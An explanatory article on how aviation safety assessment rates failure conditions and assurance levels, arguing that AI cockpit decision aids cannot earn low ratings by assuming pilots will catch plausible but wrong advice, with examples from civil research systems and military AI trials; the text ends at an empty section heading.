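# Failure condition classification for AI decision aids that pilots come to rely on

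## How aviation rates a function by what its failure would do

Failure condition classification is a step in the safety assessment of aircraft. Engineers work out how each function of an aircraft could fail and rate how bad the result would be. The rating determines how unlikely the failure must be and how rigorously the manufacturer has to develop the equipment and software behind the function. Flight controls therefore have to meet much stricter requirements than a reading light.

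AI software that advises pilots is hard to classify under this scheme. A decision aid gives the pilot information, a ranking or a recommendation. Its function is advisory, meaning that its output affects the aircraft only through what the pilot does. An engineer may give such a function a low rating on the assumption that the pilot will catch its mistakes. But a pilot who has come to rely on the aid may miss them, and may then do by hand what a faulty control system would have done. The problem is worst in combat aircraft, where pilots have little time to check what a screen shows them. But most of the published rules, and most measurements of how pilots behave, come from civil aviation, so the civil method has to come first.

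### From function to failure condition

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. Its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) describes one accepted way for makers of transport-category aircraft, chiefly airliners, to show that their systems are safe enough. Makers may propose other ways, but the circular's vocabulary is in common use and matches that of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

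A function is something the aircraft or one of its systems does, such as braking the wheels or showing the altitude. It can fail by stopping or by continuing to operate incorrectly. The resulting state is a failure condition, which the FAA defines as a condition "caused or contributed to by one or more failures or errors" that has a direct or consequential effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other persons. Engineers have to allow for the phase of flight, adverse weather or operating conditions, and outside events such as a bird strike.

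On a plain reading, that definition is broad enough to cover a decision aid, because an effect that comes about through the pilot's action is still consequential. The FAA also counts wrong actions by the crew and mistakes in requirements or design as errors, so a failure condition can exist when no part of the aircraft has broken.

Engineers use a functional hazard assessment (FHA) to identify failure conditions, starting early in the design and updating the assessment as the design develops. For each function, they ask what would happen if it were lost or worked incorrectly. They also consider functions together, because several conditions that are minor or major on their own can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. The equipment's inner workings matter little at this stage. The FAA gives the example of a predictive windshear system, which warns of sudden wind changes ahead of the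 aircraft. Its software may be complex, but its potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict windshear. An engineer can list the potential failures of an AI aid in the same way, without understanding how a neural network works internally.

### Severity and allowed probability

Each failure condition receives one of five severity categories. The worse the category, the rarer the condition has to be.

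| Severity category | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the flight crew | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety or operational capability | None on workload | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins or capabilities | Slight increase in workload, such as a routine change of flight plan | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
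| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins or capabilities | Discomfort, a significant increase in workload, or conditions that impair efficiency | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins or capabilities | Distress, or a workload so heavy that nobody can count on accurate or complete work | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

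A failure condition is also hazardous if it would seriously injure or kill a small number of people other than the flight crew. It is catastrophic if it would cause two or more deaths or, as a rule, if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

The crew column covers workload, distress and injury. It doesn't cover a calm crew confidently acting on a wrong recommendation, because wrong advice that raises no alarm adds no workload. A severe rating would have to be based on the effect on the aircraft and its occupants. Engineers would also have to follow the FAA's instruction to consider what they have assumed about the crew's ability to detect, diagnose and respond to the failure.

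Engineers calculate each probability as a fleet average, dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the life of all aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. For a fleet that flies 50 million hours, the limits are about 500 occurrences of a given major condition, five of a given hazardous one and a one-in-twenty chance of a given catastrophic one.

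The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. It then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each one per billion hours. The FAA keeps the number as an aid to judgement and warns that meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. A catastrophic condition must also never result from a single failure.

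Someone must choose the category before this arithmetic can begin, and the FAA calls that choice "necessarily qualitative". Engineers weigh whatever would reduce or worsen the failure's effect. Another system that performs the same function reduces it. The crew may also reduce it, if engineers can expect them to notice the failure and correct it. This allowance is called crew credit, and the case for giving advice a low rating depends on it. The category does not depend on whether a rule requires the equipment. The FAA points out that autoflight systems are optional and can still have catastrophic failure conditions, while some required equipment can have only minor ones. A manufacturer therefore cannot defend a low rating for an AI aid by saying that the aircraft could fly without it.

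The classification of a failure condition determines how much safety analysis is needed. For a minor condition, a functional hazard assessment (FHA) and an appraisal of the design and installation are usually enough, provided they establish that the function is independent of others. A hazardous or catastrophic condition normally requires a detailed safety analysis with both qualitative and quantitative parts.

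### Assurance levels, and why software has no failure rate

Failure rates suit parts that break at random or wear out. A manufacturer can run many pumps, count the breakdowns and calculate a rate. Software does not wear out, and a defect in it has been there since someone wrote it and causes a failure whenever a certain combination of inputs occurs. A manufacturer also could not establish a catastrophic-level rate by waiting for failures, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

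The FAA explains that engineers cannot test every case in complex or highly integrated systems, because they either cannot determine all the possible states or cannot run the number of tests required. Developers instead use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the possible effects of a failure, the more rigorous this work must be. Development assurance provides evidence about how people built the software, so a high assurance level does not measure how often the software will go wrong.

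Manufacturers generally follow two recommended practices from SAE International, a standards body, both revised in December 2023. ARP4761A covers safety assessment, including the procedure for the FHA and methods such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure condition and work down to the combinations of faults that could produce it. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, from writing requirements and checking that they are complete and correct to verifying that the finished design meets them. It also contains the rules for assigning assurance levels. The FAA accepts the methods in the ARP4754 and ARP4761 series when manufacturers apply them correctly, but does not require them.

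A function's assurance level depends on its worst failure condition. The level is A if that condition is catastrophic, B if it is hazardous, C if it is major, D if it is minor and E if it has no safety effect. Manufacturers can sometimes justify a lower level for one part of a system if an independent part would contain its errors.

For software, the letter determines which objectives developers must meet and document under DO-178C, a standard from the American body RTCA. The objectives cover planning, requirements, code, testing and the control of changes. There are 71 at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. At level C, tests must exercise every statement in the program. At B, they must also make every decision in the code come out each possible way. At A, developers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. The largest drop in the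 number of objectives is between C, for major failure conditions, and D, for minor ones, so rating a failure condition as minor when it should have been major removes more than half of them.

### An attitude display, step by step

An attitude display shows whether the aircraft's nose is up or down and whether its wings are level. Pilots depend on it to keep the aircraft upright in cloud, where they can't see the horizon. An FHA of this function would list the loss of one pilot's display, the loss of every display, and a display that shows the wrong attitude, which can be worse than a blank screen because the pilot may follow it.

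Losing every attitude display in cloud is a catastrophic failure condition if the crew could no longer fly and land safely. The manufacturer cannot lower the rating because most flying takes place in clear air, since the FAA advises applicants to use a probability of 1 for meeting weather that the aircraft is designed to fly in on instruments. The limit is therefore 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and no single failure may cause the condition. Losing only one display is less severe because the crew can still read the same information on the others.

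Now suppose that the catastrophic condition takes two failures: a fault that blanks the main displays, and a standby instrument that has already failed without anyone noticing. The manufacturer first has to show that adding further protection, such as a monitor for the hidden failure, is impractical. If the chance that the standby instrument is already dead is one in 1,000, the fault in the main displays may occur no more than about once per million flight hours:

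10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹

The multiplication holds only if the two failures are independent. If the main displays and the standby instrument all run the same program, one programming error could blank them all at once, and calculations about worn parts would not reveal it. The display function therefore gets level A, and its software must meet all the DO-178C objectives unless the manufacturer can justify a lower level by using independent designs.

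### AI decision aids in the cockpit

An AI decision aid provides information or recommendations using software that analyses data by AI methods, often with a model trained on examples. The publicly documented aids are mostly research systems and flight trials. Some combine advice with control, so each function needs its own classification.

The Intelligent Pilot Advisory System of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) is a research platform for airline cockpits that only advises the crew. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) describes how it helps a crew choose an alternate airport after a technical fault. The system recognises the fault, shows how it affects the flight and calculates the requirements an airport must meet. It then uses coloured icons to rate each candidate airport on distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility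 and airport operations. Pilots can open a page listing the factors behind each rating. Ternus extended the system to routine flights, where it monitors conditions along the route, and tested that version with 18 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. If the system ranked an unsuitable airport first, the aircraft would divert there only if the crew followed the advice.

Centaur, an AI agent from the European defence company Helsing, both controls the aircraft and advises the pilot. It flew aboard a Gripen E fighter three times, first on 28 May 2025 and last on 3 June. According to Saab (2025), which makes the Gripen, the agent carried out complex manoeuvres autonomously in a combat setting beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors to find an opponent, and "cued the pilot to fire". Helsing (2025) likewise says that once the pilot switches Centaur on, it has full control of the aircraft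 for combat manoeuvres, while commands to fire go to the pilot. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. The weapons were simulated, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*.

A wrong turn by Centaur would be a failure of control, while a wrong cue to fire would be a failure of advice and, with live weapons, would do harm only if the pilot decided to shoot. The Gripen E keeps its mission software separate from its flight-critical software. AIN (2025) reported that this lets Saab add mission software without expensive clearance testing. Such separation can stop a defect in an AI agent from corrupting the programs that keep the aircraft flying, but it does not protect against a wrong cue, because the cue does harm through the pilot's decision.

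Saab has since flown its own agent, which controlled the aircraft autonomously (Singsit, 2026, *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*). Saab also intends its agents to help pilots with tactical decisions and expects the technology to enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*.

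Other military trials have tested assistants that only advise. Murdock, a portable assistant from the Californian company Beacon AI, logged 20 flight hours aboard three operational US Air Force KC-46A tankers in August and September 2026. It takes data from the aircraft's avionics and gives the crew information in real time. Anews' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026) reports that, according to the company, Murdock does not modify flight-critical systems or take control, and the crew makes all operational decisions. The US Air Force and Stanford University have tried an iPad assistant that searches manuals and emergency procedures. Twenty-four test pilot students flew a Learjet 25 with and without it, and the researchers were still analysing the results when FlightGlobal published *US Air Force partners with Stanford University to test cockpit AI*.

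The advice with the gravest possible consequences comes from Project Overwatch, a trial on the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin (2026), the aircraft's maker, reports that an AI model resolved ambiguities about the identity of emitters (the sources of signals that the aircraft's sensors pick up) and put its own combat identification on the pilot's display. Engineers then labelled new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight. On a civil airliner, the FAA would expect at least an assessment of how such a change affects the existing safety case. The F-35 comes under military rules, which have their own severity categories, and Lockheed Martin does not describe the safety checks on the retrained model. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) raised a doubt about reliability, because unfriendly states hide what their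 aircraft can do, which makes good training data scarce. For now, the pilot reviews the model's output and, as The Jerusalem Post reported, is entirely responsible for the final decision.

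## The argument that advice needs less assurance than control

Reports of the trials with Murdock and the F-35 stress that the pilot keeps the final decision. That is a statement about who decides, not about assurance levels, but it suggests a reason for giving an aid a low one. The FAA's circular contains material for each step of the reasoning without setting it out as a whole. It runs as follows:

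1. Engineers judge the severity of a failure condition after allowing for what the crew would do about it.
2. Advice has no effect on the aircraft until a pilot acts on it.
3. A trained pilot will recognise bad advice and reject it.
4. Wrong advice is therefore a minor failure condition, or at most a major one, and assurance level D or C is enough.

This argument has considerable merit. Civil certification relies on crews throughout, and the FAA lists crew procedures among the accepted techniques of fail-safe design, along with backup systems and component separation. Pilots also often deal with unreliable information, such as forecasts that turn out wrong. If engineers rated every source of information by what would happen if a pilot obeyed it blindly, a weather report might need the same rigour as the flight controls. Developers might then leave a useful aid out of the cockpit because they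 could not afford to certify it, and pilots would lose advice that was usually right. Pilots also have a fallback, since they can ignore the aid and fly the aircraft as they do now.

When an aid stops working, for example because its screen goes blank, the crew know they have lost it and return to their charts and manuals. That fallback works well, so a minor rating may be fair for this kind of failure. But the worst failure condition sets the assurance level, so the case for a low level depends on what happens when the aid keeps running and gives wrong advice.

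### Effects that pass through the pilot

The FAA's definition of a failure condition covers the consequences of advice, even though advice does not move a control surface. If a crew follows a recommendation and lands on a runway that is too short, the overrun counts as one of those consequences. The pilot's part in the sequence gives engineers another step to examine, but it does not remove the effect.

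Engineers classify a failure condition by the resulting state of the aircraft, regardless of who is to blame. Crew errors and design errors can both contribute to a failure condition, so the classification would not change if a manufacturer argued that the pilot made the mistake by accepting the recommendation.

Missing advice can also do harm when the pilot does nothing, so it is not quite true that advice has no effect until a pilot acts. For example, an aid that monitors the weather along the route might fail to report that fog has closed the destination. A crew that has come to expect a message in such cases may fly on. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself, and so to follow its cues or miss what it does not report.

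### Crew credit and its three conditions

Crew credit lets engineers lower a severity rating, but the FAA says manufacturers should not use crew action "in lieu of appropriate system design, integrity, and availability requirements". A manufacturer may count on an alert crew in addition to a soundly developed aid, but not as a reason to develop the aid less carefully. This restriction is already a problem for the argument, which uses the pilot's presence to justify less development work.

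The FAA also has engineers assess a failure twice, once assuming the crew responds and once assuming the crew does nothing or responds late. If inaction would have a severe effect, the failure may count as an unsafe system operating condition. In that case, the regulation behind the circular requires the aircraft's systems to give the crew information about the condition in time to correct it. The second assessment doesn't automatically raise the severity category, but a manufacturer that relies on the crew to prevent a catastrophe must inform them.

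Whenever a safety analysis depends on the crew recognising and responding to a situation, the applicant (the company seeking approval) should verify three things. First, the system must provide the indication that the crew are supposed to act on, and its sensors and logic must always detect the situation, whatever its cause, the phase of flight or the operating conditions. Second, the crew must actually recognise the indication. Third, it must be reasonable to expect that they can take the necessary action successfully and in time.

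The FAA expects applicants to carry out these checks with engineers, pilots and human factors specialists, and to consider service experience and what would happen if the crew performed the action badly or not at all. Complex cases may need a simulator or flight test. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength, or jeopardise other safety tasks. The applicant must also ensure that the flight manual contains every crew action that lowered a severity rating.

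A hydraulic pump's low-pressure light shows how this works. When the pump fails, a separate sensor detects the drop in pressure and the light comes on. Pilots know what the light means and have a procedure they can complete in the time available. Engineers can check every part of that sequence before the aircraft enters service.

Engineers do not have to estimate how often a pilot would miss the light. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. If the indications are recognisable and the required actions do not cause an excessive workload, engineers may assume that the crew makes the correction satisfactorily. If the crew could not do what the analysis requires, the applicant has to change the task or the system.

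### A wrong recommendation that looks right

In a hypothetical failure of the German Aerospace Center's airport adviser, an airliner loses part of its braking and needs a longer runway than usual. Because of a design error, the aid calculates the landing distance as if the brakes were intact. Its top-ranked airport has good weather, a short flying time and a runway that is 300 metres too short, which the aid marks as suitable.

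The aid detects no failure, so its screen looks the same as it would with a correct recommendation. The crew can open the page that lists the factors behind the rating, but that page shows the same miscalculated distance. The FAA also accepts cues from the aircraft's own behaviour, such as wing buffeting near a stall, but here the aircraft behaves normally until it is on the runway and cannot stop.

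The other two conditions for crew credit apply only if there is an indication for the crew to recognise. Without one, a crew might have forty minutes before landing, ample time to correct the mistake, and never use it because they don't know about the mistake. Their workload would also stay low because nobody has noticed the problem, and an engineer who looked only at workload might count that in favour of credit.

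A confidence score beside each recommendation might not solve this. If the score came from the same software and data as the recommendation, one error could make both wrong. To justify crew credit, the score would have to fall whenever the recommendation was dangerously wrong, across all the causes and conditions the FAA lists. Pilots would also have to notice the lower score and treat it as a reason to reject the advice.

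Some wrong advice would meet the conditions. If the aid recommended an airport that the crew knew was closed, or one beyond their fuel range, they could recognise the mistake from information they already had. The manufacturer could also write a procedure requiring the crew to work out the landing distance from the flight manual before accepting any recommendation. A difference between their figure and the aid's would then be the indication. The engineers would still have to show that crews do the calculation properly during a real diversion. An FHA should therefore treat obviously wrong advice and plausibly wrong advice as separate failure conditions. Crew credit may be justified for the obvious kind, but the plausible kind is likely to set the assurance level.

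A manufacturer could instead add an independent monitor that checks each recommendation and warns the crew about bad ones. The FAA expects the monitor's reliability to suit the severity of the failure it guards against. If a wrong recommendation without a warning would be catastrophic, the probability of a wrong recommendation combined with a failed monitor must meet the limit for catastrophic conditions. The FAA also treats the loss of a warning as a separate failure condition and rates it major unless the applicant can show otherwise. A manufacturer that added a monitor to keep the aid at level D would therefore normally have to develop the monitor to at least level C.

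If the manufacturer cannot justify taking credit for the crew catching wrong advice, and following that advice would be catastrophic, a higher assurance level would not be enough. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, so the aid would also need an independent check, either in the equipment or in a procedure that crews have been shown to follow.

The conditions are even harder to meet in a fighter. When Centaur cues the pilot to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, the pilot cannot check the target by looking outside. The pilot's displays may draw on the same sensors as the agent, and the pilot may have only seconds to decide. A single-seat aircraft has no second pilot to question the cue. The FAA's circular does not govern military aircraft, but anyone who gives such a cue a low rating because the pilot decides has to answer the same three questions about what the pilot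 would see, whether the pilot would recognise it and how much time would remain.

### The rules and their use

The main fault is that engineers applying the method could reach the low rating only by assuming that a trained pilot will notice bad advice, and the FAA's guidance tells them to verify that assumption. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), a guide from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), tells developers to assume instead that crews make errors even when they are well trained, healthy, rested and alert. Training may make a pilot better at spotting bad advice, but it isn't evidence that the pilot will spot it.

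The FAA also wants applicants to identify and justify the assumptions in a safety analysis. Applicants can test an assumption against experience with similar equipment, if they allow for differences in design and use. If a new AI aid has no similar equipment in service, the FAA asks for extra conservatism in the analysis or the design, or for evidence that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong. Applicants could not show this for a minor rating of the airport adviser, because the rating assumes that the crew will notice the short runway and change their plan. If they don't notice, the result could be an overrun with deaths.

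Weaknesses in the guidance also make the mistake easy. Its conditions for crew credit suit failures that become apparent and that the crew then correct. *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the FAA's proposal for the present version of the regulation, explains "corrective action" as crew procedures for use after a failure is detected. The circular has engineers consider a crew who respond late, badly or not at all, but it does not describe a crew who respond promptly and competently to false information. The FAA mentions overreliance, but it means too much dependence on crew and maintenance actions as a safeguard, not pilots depending too much on a machine.

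Another weakness comes from the order of the work. The three checks apply where the applicant's analysis identifies a crew action as necessary for compliance. An engineer who writes "advisory only, no direct effect" has identified no such action, although the rating depends on one. The minor rating then reduces the analysis that follows, so the work that might have exposed the unsupported assumption may never be done. The written method doesn't permit the argument, but it relies on the person classifying the function to notice that "advisory only" contains an assumption about the crew.

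### Severity or probability

Reliance may not belong in a judgement of severity. On one flight a crew may follow a wrong recommendation to use a runway that is too short, and on the next they may catch the same mistake, but using that runway would be equally dangerous both times. Reliance changes how often bad advice leads to an accident, so on this view it belongs in the calculation of probability.

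Let *p* be the probability per flight hour that the aid gives a plausible but dangerous recommendation, and let *q* be the probability that the crew follow it when it does. The probability per flight hour of the harmful outcome is then *p* × *q*. If that outcome is catastrophic, the design has to satisfy

*p* × *q* ≤ 10⁻⁹

This shows how heavily the argument for low assurance relies on the pilot. If *p* were at the limit for a minor failure condition, 10⁻³, *q* could be no more than 10⁻⁶, so crews would have to reject all but one in a million of the dangerous recommendations. If *p* were at the limit for a major condition, 10⁻⁵, they could follow at most one in 10,000. Even at the limit for a hazardous condition, 10⁻⁷, they could follow at most one in 100.

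Manufacturers would struggle to demonstrate such figures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews follow fewer than one in 10,000 dangerous recommendations, researchers would need about 30,000 independent trials in which no crew followed one. To show a rate below one in a million, they would need about three million. The trials might also change how crews behave. GAMA warns that a test designed to produce a particular crew error may require the experimenters to prime the participants, which can affect the result. Pilots who suspect the aid will be wrong will probably check it more carefully than on an ordinary flight.

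GAMA tells applicants to assume that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of a crew error or all the sequences of events in which one might occur. Estimating *p* is also a problem, because a trained model's measured error rate on a set of test cases gives *p* only if those cases match the situations that crews will meet.

Civil practice avoids the multiplication by accounting for the crew in the severity category, with a yes-or-no judgement. Engineers set *q* to zero if they grant crew credit and to one if they refuse it. The FAA also lets applicants take credit in quantitative analyses, where they may likewise treat an action that meets the conditions as done. They don't multiply by an estimated chance that the pilot will do it.

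This simplification is sensible for a fire bell, because nearly every crew will hear the bell and act, so *q* is close to zero. With plausible wrong advice, *q* could be almost anything. Suppose that crews would follow one dangerous recommendation in ten. If engineers round *q* up to one, they hold *p* to 10⁻⁹, which makes the catastrophic outcome ten times rarer than the limit and the aid more expensive than it has to be. If they round *q* down to zero and accept a minor rating, *p* may be 10⁻³. The outcome can then occur once in 10,000 flight hours, which is 100,000 times the limit and can defeat the purpose of the classification.

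Another reason not to treat *q* as fixed is that it may depend on the aid's record. Crews have cause to check an aid that often makes mistakes, but they may stop checking after a year of good advice. Improving the software could therefore lower *p* while raising *q*. Experiments on how often pilots follow wrong advice can help engineers judge the size of this effect, even if the results are not precise enough to use in the multiplication.

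Keeping reliance in the severity judgement is therefore defensible for practical reasons, provided that engineers refuse credit they cannot verify. The category then describes what would happen if the crew followed the advice, not how often they will follow it.

### What the 2020 reform act adds

Section 115 of the U.S. Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 and GAMA's method for analysing crew error both came out of the response to the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Section 115, headed "System safety assessments and other requirements", concerns amended type certificates. A type certificate is the regulator's approval of an aircraft design, and manufacturers apply for an amended one when they change an approved design.

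According to the FAA, the act obliges the agency to require a system safety assessment for each proposed change it considers significant. Applicants must assess how individual errors, malfunctions or failures would affect the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times. They must also update the assessment when they make further significant changes, give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions, and keep documents that let a reader trace what has changed.

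The duty to disclose assumptions matters most for advice. If a manufacturer gives an AI aid a low severity rating because it expects pilots to reject the aid's mistakes, that expectation is an assumption of the assessment, and the manufacturer should give it to the FAA with the supporting evidence. The FAA can then ask how the manufacturer verified it. But the earlier difficulty with "advisory only" suggests that disclosure works only if the manufacturer recognises that it has made an assumption.

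*FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities* (Abbott, 2021) describes another provision of the act, section 119(b), which bars the FAA from issuing a new or amended type certificate unless the applicant has accounted for realistic assumptions about how long pilots need to respond to non-normal conditions. This requirement helps less, because response time runs from something the pilot can notice to the pilot's action, and a crew who never notice a wrong recommendation have no response time to measure. Much of the related work has the same limit. When the paper was written, the FAA was starting a review of research on how quickly pilots respond to alerts, but engineers can learn little from such research about advice that arrives without an alert.

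The FAA did not think section 115 changed much in substance. It said the existing regulation already required such assessments for every design change that affected systems, not just significant ones, and that applicants already had to consider warning cues, corrective action and the crew's ability to detect faults. It proposed moving that list of considerations from the regulation to the circular, which now contains an expanded version. The circular does not have the force of law, but the regulation still requires that crews be informed about unsafe system operating conditions.

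The final rule took effect on 26 September 2024. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) links the circular's guidance on assumptions to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. The Board had asked for written guidance and training to ensure that applicants identify and justify the assumptions in safety assessments of designs with new technology. It had also asked for an appropriate level of conservatism in the analysis or design. An AI decision aid is new technology in this sense, and applicants most need to justify what they assume about the pilot.

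A committee set up by the US Department of Transportation went further. As Abbott records, it recommended more consistent use of systematic assessments of human performance and error to complement system safety assessments. It wanted tests with several failures at once and with trained pilots representative of the product's users. It also wanted operators to monitor the aircraft in service to check whether the safety assessment's assumptions were correct. For a decision aid, such monitoring could reveal that crews had stopped checking its recommendations, which tests on newly trained pilots would probably miss.

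### GAMA's human error analysis

GAMA (2023) reviewed the human factors recommendations that followed the accidents. Its twelve main topics included crew assumptions, pilot response time and functional hazard assessment. GAMA itself recommended that the industry create a method for analysing crew errors. Applicants already had to design equipment that helps crews manage their errors, but GAMA knew of no industry guidance on how to assess those errors. It published a method in December 2024 and submitted it to the regulators of the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil. Companies may use this method or keep their own.

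The analysis resembles an FHA but starts from a mistake by the crew. A team with knowledge of human factors, flying, system design and system safety breaks a task into steps. For each step, the team asks what a pilot could do wrong, using a published list of error types such as doing the wrong task, doing the right one too late or misreading information. It then follows each error through to its outcome twice, first with no credit for anything that would prevent or correct the error and then with credit for the available mitigations, and each time assigns a category from the FAA's severity scale.

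The difference between an error's ratings with and without mitigations shows how much its severity depends on them. GAMA says an error deserves special attention if, for example, it is catastrophic without mitigations and major with them. An ordinary FHA may record only the rating that remains after crew credit. If engineers also recorded the rating without that credit, a reviewer could see whether "minor" meant the error was harmless or the engineers expected the pilot to catch it.

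GAMA defines mitigations as systems and equipment that can block a wrong input, help the crew notice and undo an error, or help them manage its effects. Its examples also include cross-checks between pilots, such as one asking the other before making an input. The developer has to show that the mitigation will be available, that someone or something will use it in the time the scenario allows, and that it will lead to the claimed outcome. A second, independent calculation of landing distance might meet this standard, but a general belief that good pilots notice bad advice would not.

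For an error in normal conditions, GAMA accepts a final severity of major or less. If the result is still hazardous or catastrophic after the developer has considered every practicable mitigation, the developer may consider how likely the error is. GAMA also makes this a yes-or-no judgement about whether the error can be "reasonably expected in service". Switch guards, confirmation steps and controls with different shapes can help show that it cannot. GAMA lists factors that make an error more likely, including complex automation, the task of monitoring it, time pressure, boredom, habit and expectation bias (seeing what one expects to see). Most of these could affect a pilot who works with a decision aid every day.

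The method is hard to apply when the aid makes the original mistake. GAMA sets no acceptable severity for errors that crews make while responding to a failure, because the failure already has its own severity. When a crew accepts a plausible but wrong recommendation, a failure is under way, but the crew believes that conditions are normal. The guide does not specify whether to treat the crew's error as one made in normal conditions or as one made in response to a failure.

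It is also uncertain whether pilots who accept wrong advice have made an error in GAMA's sense. GAMA does not count it as a crew error when pilots follow a documented procedure that is incorrect or incomplete, and it leaves the faulty procedure to subject specialists. This guidance covers written procedures, not software recommendations, but a developer could extend the reasoning and leave the acceptance of wrong advice out of the human error analysis. If the same developer's FHA had already rated the aid as minor because the crew would catch its mistakes, neither analysis would cover what happens when the crew misses them.

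## Misleading information, and what makes it hazardous

The two analyses differ on wrong advice that a crew believes. The FAA calls such information misleading and has rated many examples of it on ordinary cockpit displays. Those displays don't use AI, but like a decision aid, they affect the aircraft through what the pilot does after reading them.

### Loss, detected error and undetected error

*Electronic Flight Displays* (AC 25-11B, 2014), the FAA's advisory circular on the screens in airliner cockpits, covers three failures that also apply to a decision aid. In a loss, the information disappears. In a detected error, the information is wrong, but the system flags it or the crew can easily see the mistake. In an undetected error, the crew would find the mistake difficult or impossible to detect, and the information is "assumed to be correct". The FAA reserves the word "misleading" for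 undetected errors.

For the airport adviser, a blank screen would be a loss of function, a recommendation to land on another continent would be an error that pilots detect, and a runway wrongly marked as long enough would be an error that they don't detect.

The FAA's glossary defines misleading information as incorrect information "not detected by the flightcrew because it appears as correct and credible". Under the FAA's definition, the information is no longer misleading if a monitor detects the error and tells the crew, or if the error is obvious. The same wrong figure may therefore be misleading on one aircraft but not on another.

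The slight difference between the two wordings matters because engineers can judge before the first flight whether an error would be difficult to detect, but whether it is detected depends on the crew. An engineer who used the glossary definition and assumed an alert crew could conclude that an aid never produces misleading information because the crew would catch every mistake, which is the unsupported assumption behind "advisory only".

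For the most important flight data, the FAA recommends monitoring that detects wrong values and removes them from the screen or puts an X through the display. The pilot then loses the data instead of seeing an undetected error. The part that flags the error should be independent of the part that failed, so the processor that calculates a value should not also check it.

### Why a wrong display can be worse than a blank one

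The FAA gives example severity ratings based on displays it has already certified, but manufacturers still have to assess their own designs. The table below compares the ratings for lost information with those for misleading information of the same kind.

| Information | Lost | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | All primary displays: major to hazardous | Both primary displays: catastrophic |
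| Barometric altitude | All primary displays: major to hazardous | Both primary displays: catastrophic |
| Airspeed | All primary displays: major to hazardous | Both primary displays, with stall or overspeed warning also lost: catastrophic |
| Heading | Stabilised heading, with a simple compass still available: major | Both pilots' primary displays: major to hazardous |
| Navigation | All navigation displays: major | Both pilots' displays: major to hazardous |
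| Required engine indications, more than one engine | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Vertical speed | All displays: major | Both pilots' displays: major |

In the attitude row, losing the primary displays is catastrophic only if the standby instrument also fails, but misleading information on both primary displays is catastrophic even if the standby works.

The FAA describes two roles for the standby display, which are replacing primary displays that have failed and settling disagreements between them. If the primary displays go blank, the crew know at once that they need the standby, but if both show the same wrong attitude, there is no disagreement to prompt the crew to check it. A pilot who does glance at the standby sees one small instrument contradicting two large ones and has to decide which to believe.

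When displays are misleading, normal flying makes the situation worse. Suppose an aircraft is flying level in cloud, but both primary displays show it banked 20 degrees to the left. The pilot rolls right until the displays show level wings, which leaves the aircraft banked 20 degrees to the right. The pilot has made the correction that training requires, and the displays appear to confirm that it worked.

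An independent source of information can reduce the severity of a failure. The catastrophic rating for airspeed assumes that the crew have also lost the stall or overspeed warning, which might have revealed the error. The FAA also allows lower ratings for heading failures if the manufacturer can show that the crew have correct information about their track over the ground.

Misleading heading on both primary displays is at least as severe as the comparable loss, in which the crew lose stabilised heading but still have the backup compass. That loss is only major. Losing every heading display is catastrophic, and so more severe than misleading heading on both primary displays, but it includes losing the backup compass.

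The severity of misleading information depends on how crews use it, so it does not always deserve a high rating. The FAA sets minimum performance standards for types of equipment in technical standard orders (TSOs). Its draft order for receivers of broadcast weather and flight information, *TSO-C157d* (2022), classifies both misleading information and loss of function as minor failure conditions.

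The failure ratings for engine gauges are a useful precedent for AI aids. If the gauges show more thrust than the engines are producing during take-off, the crew may continue with too little power. The FAA warns that this can lead directly to a high-speed runway overrun or a collision with an obstacle, and it has debated and upheld the catastrophic rating many times. Like decision aids, thrust gauges and attitude displays affect the aircraft only through the pilot, yet both can have catastrophic failure conditions.

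When an AI aid gives wrong advice, charts help only if the crew have some reason to open them. This weakens an objection a manufacturer could make, that pilots in cloud have to use an attitude display but can ignore an AI aid and consult their charts.

Of the failure conditions the FAA rates, the display of misleading crew procedures is the closest to a bad recommendation from a decision aid. The FAA rates it anywhere from major to catastrophic, depending on the procedure and the situation. An example would be an electronic checklist that led the crew to shut down the wrong engine. The FAA does not cap the severity of such a failure on the ground that a checklist only gives instructions.

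### The dispute over the definition

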